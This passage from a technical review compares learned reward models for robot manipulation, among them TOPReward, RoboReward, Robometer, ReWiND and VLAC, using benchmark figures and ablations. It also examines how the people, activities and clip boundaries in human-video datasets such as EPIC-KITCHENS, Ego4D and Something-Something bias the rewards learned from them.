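When Liang and colleagues tested both methods on scenes outside Robometer's training data, Robometer reached a Pearson correlation of 0.94 on the raw scores, while TOPReward with the same Qwen model reached only 0.40. Chen and colleagues also used Pearson correlation and report 0.86 and 0.92 for TOPReward, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why the two teams' results for it differ. Differences in the prompt, the robots or the camera angles may explain it. Each team found that its own method did best, so neither set of results is enough to decide which model to use.

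To get a progress curve, TOPReward rescales the scores within each video so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Even if a robot never touches the drawer, its best moment gets a 1. The rescaled scores therefore can't separate a failed attempt from a successful one, and they aren't available until the video ends, so only the raw probabilities can serve as a reward during practice.

A model can also order frames well without using the instruction. To check for this, Chen and colleagues scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions, then normalised the scores so that they summed to 1 for each video and for each instruction. The matching instruction's share averaged 0.42 for TOPReward and 0.15 for Robometer, compared with 0.05 for chance. TOPReward's scores clearly depend on the instruction, but on average more than half of each video's total went to the wrong instructions.

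TOPReward's scores also helped choose what a real robot should copy. The team collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and gave more weight to steps where the probability rose. A tenfold rise multiplied a step's weight by 1.58, and a tenfold fall by 0.63. The robot's total score, which included partial credit, rose from 28.7 out of 60 with equal weights to 40.7. It improved on all six tasks, though it still scored only 3 out of 10 at putting a toy car in a box. The robot did not practise with TOPReward as its reward, so it had no chance to exploit the model's errors.

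### Why successes alone mislead

A model trained only on videos of robots successfully following instructions can do well by learning that tasks tend to end with the arm pulling back, so training does little to make it use the instruction. The videos never show an arm pulling back from a drawer that it was supposed to close but left open. Such failures are common when a robot is learning by trial and error.

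Adding failures is hard because most public robot data consists of demonstrations by skilled operators. Failed attempts also have no obvious progress labels. If a robot carries a cup most of the way to the sink and drops it, people may disagree about whether its progress is 70 per cent or zero.

One remedy is to play part of a successful demonstration forwards and then in reverse, as *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does. A drawer clip might show frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, with progress labels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. This teaches the model that progress can fall. With this reward, robots learned variations of tasks without new demonstrations. ReWiND did twice as well as its baselines in simulation and improved the existing policy of a real two-armed robot about fivefold. However, the rewound clips still match their instructions, and real accidents rarely look like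 successes in reverse.

*VLAC* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a before image, an after image and the instruction, and returns a positive number for progress or a negative one for a setback. Swapping the images reverses the sign, so each pair provides one example of progress and one of a setback. On four real tasks, robots practising with VLAC improved their success rate from about 30 per cent to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts.

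A signed change suits reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each step. But total progress has to be calculated by adding up the changes, which also adds up their errors. If each comparison is 0.01 too high, the total after a hundred comparisons is too high by a whole task. VLAC also transferred poorly to Liang and colleagues' test of 100 robot attempts in new scenes, where it often labelled successes as failures. Its average F1 score for detecting failures was 0.16, compared with 0.81 for Robometer.

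### Changing the instruction

*RoboReward* creates examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. With the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", the same video shows a complete failure. With "place pepper in the shelf", it shows partial progress, because the robot did pick up the pepper. A vision-language model describes each video, language models propose alternative instructions, and a final check rejects examples whose grade doesn't fit. The procedure also cuts successful videos short and keeps the original instruction, which gives training examples of unfinished tasks.

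The grades run from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. The training set has about 45,000 examples, all of robots. Some are naturally failed attempts from RoboArena, where people grade robot policies on one type of arm. A person checked every grade in the test set.

The table shows the average error in grades for the smaller of the two RoboReward models, and for the general model it started from.

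| Training | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| With changed instructions added | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| With changed instructions and shortened videos added | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training without the artificial failures left the model worse overall than no training. Every recording outside RoboArena had a grade of 5, so the model probably learned to give high grades to the robots in those recordings. It improved only on RoboArena, which supplied real failures. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that footage of only successes can make a reward model worse, and that real failures from one robot don't correct the problem for other robots.

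The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an error of 0.91. In simulation, more accurate reward models led to better policies (a correlation of 0.83), and learned progress grades worked better than a learned judgment of success or failure.

### How far the model falls short of a person

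*RoboReward* then compared three rewards on a real robot arm, one from a person and two from models. Each was given at the end of an attempt. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models graded progress from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials after practice with each reward.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
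| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward fell short of the person by 25 percentage points on the first task (five trials) and 10 on the second (two trials). Each task had only 20 trials, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain. RoboReward's eight-trial lead over Gemini on the first task is harder to attribute to chance. The person gave less detailed feedback than RoboReward, so the shortfall probably comes from errors in RoboReward's grades.

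The arm began learning these tasks with a policy trained on robot demonstrations, and practice adjusted the random noise from which that policy generates its movements. As in the hand-guided door opening of 2016, the reward only had to identify the better movements.

### Comparing whole attempts

Robometer learns from failures without needing progress labels for them. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length doesn't reveal which is better. It estimates progress and success at each frame of the first video, and predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. If it assigns the better video a probability *p*, the comparison loss is −log *p*, which is 0.22 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.69 at 0.5. People will agree that a cup in the sink is better than a dropped cup, even though they may not agree on how much progress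 the dropped cup represents.

Each pair shows a success and a failure at the same task, two different tasks of which only one matches the instruction, or a normal clip and a rewound one. About 140,000 of the training recordings come from collections that include failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Some of the simulated failures are demonstrations replayed with random errors in the robot's movements.

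The next table shows what each part contributed in scenes outside the training data. The middle column gives Kendall's rank correlation between the models' final scores and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

| Training | Order of frames | Order of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
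| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Same data, but without a pretrained vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first three models order frames about equally well, but the third is twice as good as the first at ordering attempts. Testing only frame order would therefore have missed the benefit of comparisons and failures. The model in the last row, an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, fails almost completely, so a million recordings did not make up for the missing pretraining.

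On a real robot arm, practice with Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20 to 85 per cent in under 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent for practice with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, practice with Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 70 per cent, while practice with RoboReward produced no improvement. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. Robometer's output also determined when each attempt ended, so a person only had to put the objects back.

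*RoboReward* used its larger model on a different robot, so its results don't contradict the results above. Both papers give success rates over 20 trials. The lead of 14 successes to 4 on the two-stage task is much stronger evidence than the lead of 17 to 11 on the other task.

### How much of the training video shows people

These models belong to a line of work that began with human video, but most of them learn their rewards from robots.

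| Model | Data for reward training | Human video |
|---|---|---|
| LIV | EPIC-KITCHENS | All |
| RoboCLIP | None | In pretraining, and optionally as the demonstration |
| Video-Language Critic | Open X-Embodiment | None |
| GVL | None | Optional examples in the prompt |
| TOPReward | None | Unknown share of pretraining |
| ReWiND | Robot demonstrations | None |
| VLAC | About 300,000 human and robot recordings | Part |
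| RoboReward | About 45,000 robot examples | None |
| Robometer | About 1.06 million recordings | 3.5 to 6.9% |

Robometer's lower figure counts only the 37,030 recordings from EPIC-KITCHENS. The upper figure adds 35,902 recordings from collections that pair people with robots, and would apply if all of them showed a person. Liang and colleagues included the human clips to vary the scenes and to help the model treat different bodies alike.

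Liang and colleagues' main ablations don't test whether human video helped Robometer, because they vary the training objective, the failure data and the network, but never remove only the human clips. When Robometer was trained on RoboReward's robot data, its correlation for ordering attempts was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the better RoboReward model. Training on the full collection raised this to 0.64. The full collection adds human video, many more robots and many more failures, so the increase could come from any of them.

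The evidence for other causes is much better. RoboReward's ablation isolates the effect of artificial failures, and Robometer's isolates the effects of comparisons and of real and simulated failures. TOPReward got good results from general pretraining alone. DVD's 2021 experiments varied the amount of human video and found that it helped, but DVD started with a far narrower network than these models do. General pretraining may include many videos of people, in which case human video still contributes, but nobody outside the companies that train these models can measure how much.

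### What still goes wrong

Models still give high scores to failed attempts that look like successes. In one of *RoboReward*'s examples, the robot has to put a toy monkey on a towel, but the video ends with the monkey held above it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave this 5 out of 5. Its description of the video identified the objects correctly but had the gripper "placing the toy onto the cloth". The model seems to have filled in the usual ending, and a robot trained on such scores could learn to hold the toy over the towel without putting it down.

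Zhang and colleagues' July survey lists coarse detail as a general weakness, because many models receive only a few frames or divide progress into a few levels. They can miss a slightly misaligned part or an object that has begun to slip. In a four-minute task, Robometer's eight frames would be 34 seconds apart, so a robot could drop a cup and pick it up again between frames. Even with more frames, a weak grip can look just like a firm one until the cup falls.

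Stalls and setbacks remain difficult too. Robometer learns from comparisons, but its progress labels for successful videos are still the share of time elapsed. RoboReward, which was designed to grade finished attempts, missed nearly all setbacks in the comparison by Liang, Lin and colleagues. Artificial setbacks help only if they look like real ones, and Zhang and colleagues warn that implausible ones can introduce patterns that a robot learns to exploit.

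Large models are also slow. TOPReward runs its model once for every point on the progress curve, and Robometer processes the video again for each new estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model for frequent updates and a large one at important moments or when the small one's estimate is uncertain.

They would also like models to return no score when an arm blocks the camera or the instruction is unclear. Most current models return a score anyway, and a robot in training cannot distinguish unreliable scores from reliable ones. *Event2Reward* limits the harm from unreliable scores by using the progress estimate only as a potential-based bonus.

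## Which people and activities the videos show

Most of the rewards learned from human video draw on a few collections. Concept2Robot, DVD and HOLD used Something-Something, LIV used EPIC-KITCHENS, and VIP, V-PTR and ViVa used Ego4D. RoboCLIP used a network trained on HowTo100M. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 methods that use human video to help train robot policies, and 17 of them use Something-Something, EPIC-KITCHENS or Ego4D. A few thousand people, and the researchers who chose which of their recordings to keep, therefore strongly influence what robots learn to treat as progress.

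### How researchers gathered the videos

Goyal and colleagues recruited the people in Something-Something through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The first version has 108,499 clips by 1,133 workers, an average of about 96 each. Workers chose which templates to film and which objects to use. Software checked each clip's length and whether it was a duplicate, and a person checked that it was correct. Goyal and colleagues paid workers only for accepted jobs. The paper doesn't give the pay rate or the workers' ages or countries.

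EPIC-KITCHENS shows unscripted activity in people's home kitchens. Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, asked 32 unpaid volunteers to wear a head camera every time they entered their kitchen for three days. Fifteen lived in Bristol, eight in Toronto, eight in Catania and one in Seattle. They had to be alone and to remove portraits, mirrors and anything else that could identify them. Afterwards they watched the recordings and described their actions aloud.

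Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built *HowTo100M* from existing YouTube videos instead of recruiting people to appear in them. They took 23,611 physical tasks from WikiHow, a website of instructions, and searched YouTube for each one with "how to" in front. They kept videos with English subtitles, including automatic translations, and dropped those that had fewer than 100 views, had fewer than 100 spoken words or ran longer than 2,000 seconds. In a sample of 100 videos, 71 were instructional, 12 were video diaries and 7 were product reviews or advertisements.

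For Ego4D, 14 teams in nine countries found camera wearers by word of mouth, advertisements and notices on community boards. Some teams looked for bakers, carpenters or mechanics. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) have demographic details for 64 per cent of the wearers, and report that 45 per cent were women and 96 were over 50.

The newer collections are closer to what robot researchers need. EgoDex has about 830 hours of video of 194 tabletop tasks, with hand positions tracked throughout, according to *Zeva-Ego* (2026), which uses it to train robots. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection covering 1,965 tasks. University labs filmed six of them under a shared protocol, and companies filmed the wider range. *EgoLive* (2026) presents another large collection, recorded while people did practical work.

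| Collection | Hours | People | Where | How they took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something, first version | About 121 | 1,133 | Not reported | Paid online work |
| EPIC-KITCHENS | 55 | 32 | 4 cities | Unpaid volunteering |
| HowTo100M | 134,472 | Not counted | YouTube | Uploading a video |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | 74 places in 9 countries | Local recruitment |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 2,087 | 240 scenes | Through labs and companies |

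EgoVerse shows more than twice as many people as Ego4D, but for an average of 39 minutes each, compared with nearly four hours in Ego4D. It can therefore show many ways of folding a shirt, but much less of how one person's activities follow one another during a day.

### Whose habits become the standard

The people who wore Ego4D's cameras lived mostly in cities and college towns, and all of EPIC-KITCHENS comes from Europe and North America. If people elsewhere do a task differently, a reward function trained on these videos may give their way a lower score.

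Rank2Reward's check for unfamiliar scenes shows how large the effect could be. With a perfect classifier, the check adds to the reward the logarithm of a ratio, which is how common a scene is in the demonstrations divided by how common it is in the robot's own attempts. Suppose nine in ten people in the demonstrations leave washed cups on a rack, and one in ten dries them with a towel. If the robot tries both methods equally often and the check has a weight of 1, the reward for using the rack is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than for using the towel, even though the cups end up equally dry and nobody decided that towels were worse.

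Recording equipment also excludes some people. *HD-EPIC* (2025) recorded 41 hours of video in nine people's kitchens using glasses with built-in cameras, so people who needed glasses and couldn't wear contact lenses could not take part. Some of them may feel for a handle before pulling it, and a progress model trained without examples of this could wrongly score it as no progress.

### Which activities get filmed

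Ego4D drew on a US government survey of how people spend their time to cover daily life, although its camera wearers came from nine countries. Filming took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the videos show a lot of cooking, cleaning and crafts and few large public events. The 14 most common scenarios make up 70 per cent of the footage. HowTo100M is even more concentrated, with 83 per cent of its videos in three of its twelve categories.

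The objects in Something-Something depend on what workers had at hand. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* counts 951 clips with a mug, 619 with a drawer and 28 with a tap in the training and validation sets of the dataset's second version. These counts don't predict how well HOLD's reward works. The reward helped even with the tap, and only opening a drawer needed an extra goal image, although the videos show drawers opening (67 clips) about as often as closing (62).

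How people interpret the template may matter more. The template closest to the robot's task of pushing a cup forward is "moving something away from the camera". Of the four clips of this template that use a mug, one shows the mug sliding along a surface and three show a person moving it through the air. Someone might slide a full mug of coffee to avoid spilling it, but a worker acting out a template has no such reason. If clips with other objects are similar, a classifier trained on this template would reward a robot as much for lifting the mug as for pushing it.

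The people in EPIC-KITCHENS were cooking meals they wanted, so their movements served a real need. But they cooked alone, so the videos don't show anyone waiting for another person to finish at the sink. The EgoVerse tasks were chosen so that a typical two-armed robot could do them, which makes the footage easier to use but excludes much of what people do with their hands.

### Which attempts remain

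A person checked every Something-Something clip against its template, so a worker who dropped a book while trying to put it on a shelf would probably have had to refilm the clip. Unusually, the collection also includes failures that workers acted out, such as "trying to pour something into something, but missing so it spills next to it". More than 20 templates involve pretending. In "pretending to open something without actually opening it", the hand moves much as it would in a real attempt, but the object stays closed.

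Goyal and colleagues included these clips so that a network would have to track the object as well as the hand. The clips are useful for learning a reward function because they show convincing attempts that achieve nothing. The networks of 2017 learned little from them, since the best one tested on all 174 templates picked the wrong template 88.5 per cent of the time.

The same clips can mislead a method such as HOLD, which doesn't use the labels. Workers following one template plug something in and pull it straight out again. The first and last frames of these clips look almost the same, but HOLD's regression version learns that they are a whole clip apart.

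HowTo100M favours polished work. Miech and colleagues removed videos with few views, partly because they often looked amateurish, and a baker whose loaf collapses can film another before uploading anything. A reward function trained on the remaining videos therefore learns from many good loaves and few collapsed ones. Robot datasets that include only successes have the same shortage of failures.

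The companies that contributed to EgoVerse told people to keep their hands visible, and manual checks filtered out stretches without much manipulation. This filtering removes pauses that would distort labels based on elapsed time, but it may also remove moments when someone looks for a missing lid or stops to decide what to do next. A model trained on the remaining video may therefore not learn to give useful pauses high scores.

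### Where the clip stops

An uncut EPIC-KITCHENS recording ends just before the person leaves the kitchen. A method that treats the last frame as the goal would learn to reward approaching the door rather than completing the cooking, so someone has to cut the recording into individual actions first. Feng, Li and colleagues list this among the main open problems in learning from unstructured video.

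If a clip ends as soon as a drawer shuts, the last frame shows a hand on the handle. A reward based on similarity to that frame may be higher for a robot that keeps holding the handle than for one that lets go. If the clip ends after the hand has moved away, the last frame shows only the drawer, but the clip includes more idle time.

If someone closes a drawer over the first five frames of a clip and stands still for five more, labels based on elapsed time give the closed drawer values from 0.44 to 1. A network that minimises squared error would predict about 0.72 for it. HOLD's regression version would learn that the closed drawer is on average 2.3 steps from itself. HOLD subtracts this false distance, which in this example lowers the open drawer's average distance from 6.5 steps to 4.2, close to the true value of 4.

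Damen and colleagues had four online workers mark the start and end of each narrated action. They chose the worker who agreed best with the others, then the worker whose marks overlapped most with that person's. If the overlap was more than half of the two workers' combined span, they kept the whole span, because a single worker's marks sometimes cut the action too short. For example, if one worker marked seconds 10 to 13 and the other 10.5 to 14, the clip would run from 10 to 14. A clip of a drawer that shut at 12.5 seconds would then continue for another 1.5 seconds. LIV was trained on this collection to match the last frame of each clip with its description, so it might match "close the drawer" with a picture of the person reaching for a plate.

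The narration also determines which actions get a clip. Volunteers mentioned opening things more often than closing them, because their attention had moved to the next task by the time a door closed. The recording still shows the closing, but it is less likely to have a description that can be used to train a reward function.

Cuts in edited tutorials cause the opposite error to idling. A baking video might show four minutes of kneading, skip an hour of rising, and then show the baker shaping the loaf. A model that counts frames would put the unrisen dough one step from the risen dough, so a robot would lose almost no reward by shaping it too early. Unedited recordings can have the same gap, because volunteers for EPIC-KITCHENS and HD-EPIC stopped filming whenever they left the kitchen, and many people leave while dough rises.

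### Experiments that vary the footage

In EgoVerse, Punamiya and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether it is better to film more people or more scenes. One lab filmed up to 16 people in up to 16 scenes and trained policies to predict how a person's hands would move next. With two hours of video from a single scene, increasing the number of people from 1 to 16 improved predictions for people who weren't in the training videos. With the same group of people, adding scenes improved predictions in new scenes. Once there was a moderate amount of video, more footage of the same scenes helped little. Adding people also helped less when the videos already covered many scenes.

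These results measure errors in a policy's predictions of human movement, not a reward. Punamiya and colleagues say robot trials are needed to find out whether the same variety helps robots. A reward that depends mainly on objects might benefit less from a wider range of people, because differences in their hand movements would affect it less.

Adding human video to robot demonstrations raised scores by up to 30 per cent on most combinations of three robots and three tasks, but one robot got worse at packing groceries. The researchers suspect that its body forced it to use a different strategy from the people on film. They also found that eight hours of varied human video did little without some video matched to the robot's task and setting. With two hours of matched video, adding two hours of varied video helped, and adding eight helped more.

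DVD and ViVa both tested how well robots performed using a learned score. However, DVD varied the number of human tasks, and ViVa included or left out the whole Ego4D collection, so neither test isolates the effect of who was filmed or where clips end. HOLD's comparison with R3M changes both the training method and the videos. In their 2026 review of first-person video, Wang and colleagues similarly warn that gains in studies with mixed data may not come from human video alone.

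There is more evidence for the idling error than for the others described here, because it came up during the work on HOLD, whose reward includes a correction for it. The errors from local habits, acted motions and edited tutorials follow from how the rewards are calculated, but none of these experiments measures how large they are in practice. A direct test would train the same reward on equal amounts of footage from two groups of people, then compare how it scores completed tasks from each group.

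### What better footage would cost

Recruiting more widely takes a lot of time and labor. Ego4D took 14 teams two years, and annotating the videos took more than 250,000 hours, or about 68 hours for each hour of video. Cheaper equipment would help with the filming. EgoVerse provides a system that uses an iPhone on a head strap, which might also let people keep their glasses on.

Sampling existing videos more evenly costs less than filming more people, but it doesn't add anyone new to the data. If training gave each of EPIC-KITCHENS' four cities equal weight, the one volunteer in Seattle would count as much as all 15 in Bristol, and that person's habits would represent the whole city. In HowTo100M, drawing equally from all twelve categories would use each video in the smallest category about 100 times as often as each video in the largest. It seems better to balance broad groups that each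 include many people, and to recruit more people for groups that have only a few.

Keeping unedited recordings and failures would address several of the errors above, and Ego4D's long, unscripted videos are a good source of both. But a camera that runs all day also records visitors, children and letters on the table. Ego4D's teams generally obtained informed consent, let wearers withdraw or delete parts of their own video, and blurred faces in public places. Participants agreed to leave faces unblurred in 612 of the 3,670 hours. These protections are worthwhile, but they also affect which people and activities the videos show. People may be less willing to share video of a burnt dinner than a successful one, and EPIC-KITCHENS left out other members of the household to protect them.

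Privacy protections also limit how well outsiders can check a collection for bias. *EgoTools* (2026), which presents first-person videos of people using tools, describes consent, anonymisation and a privacy review before release, and states that the project had no formal ethics review. Its public records leave out names, institutions and exact contribution counts, which makes participants harder to identify but also hides whether a few of them supplied most of the video. The project's own researchers could test a reward function on each group of participants separately and publish only the averages, provided each group is large enough to hide the individuals in it. Ego4D's researchers could do this for only some of the camera wearers, because the dataset has no demographic details for more than a third of them.
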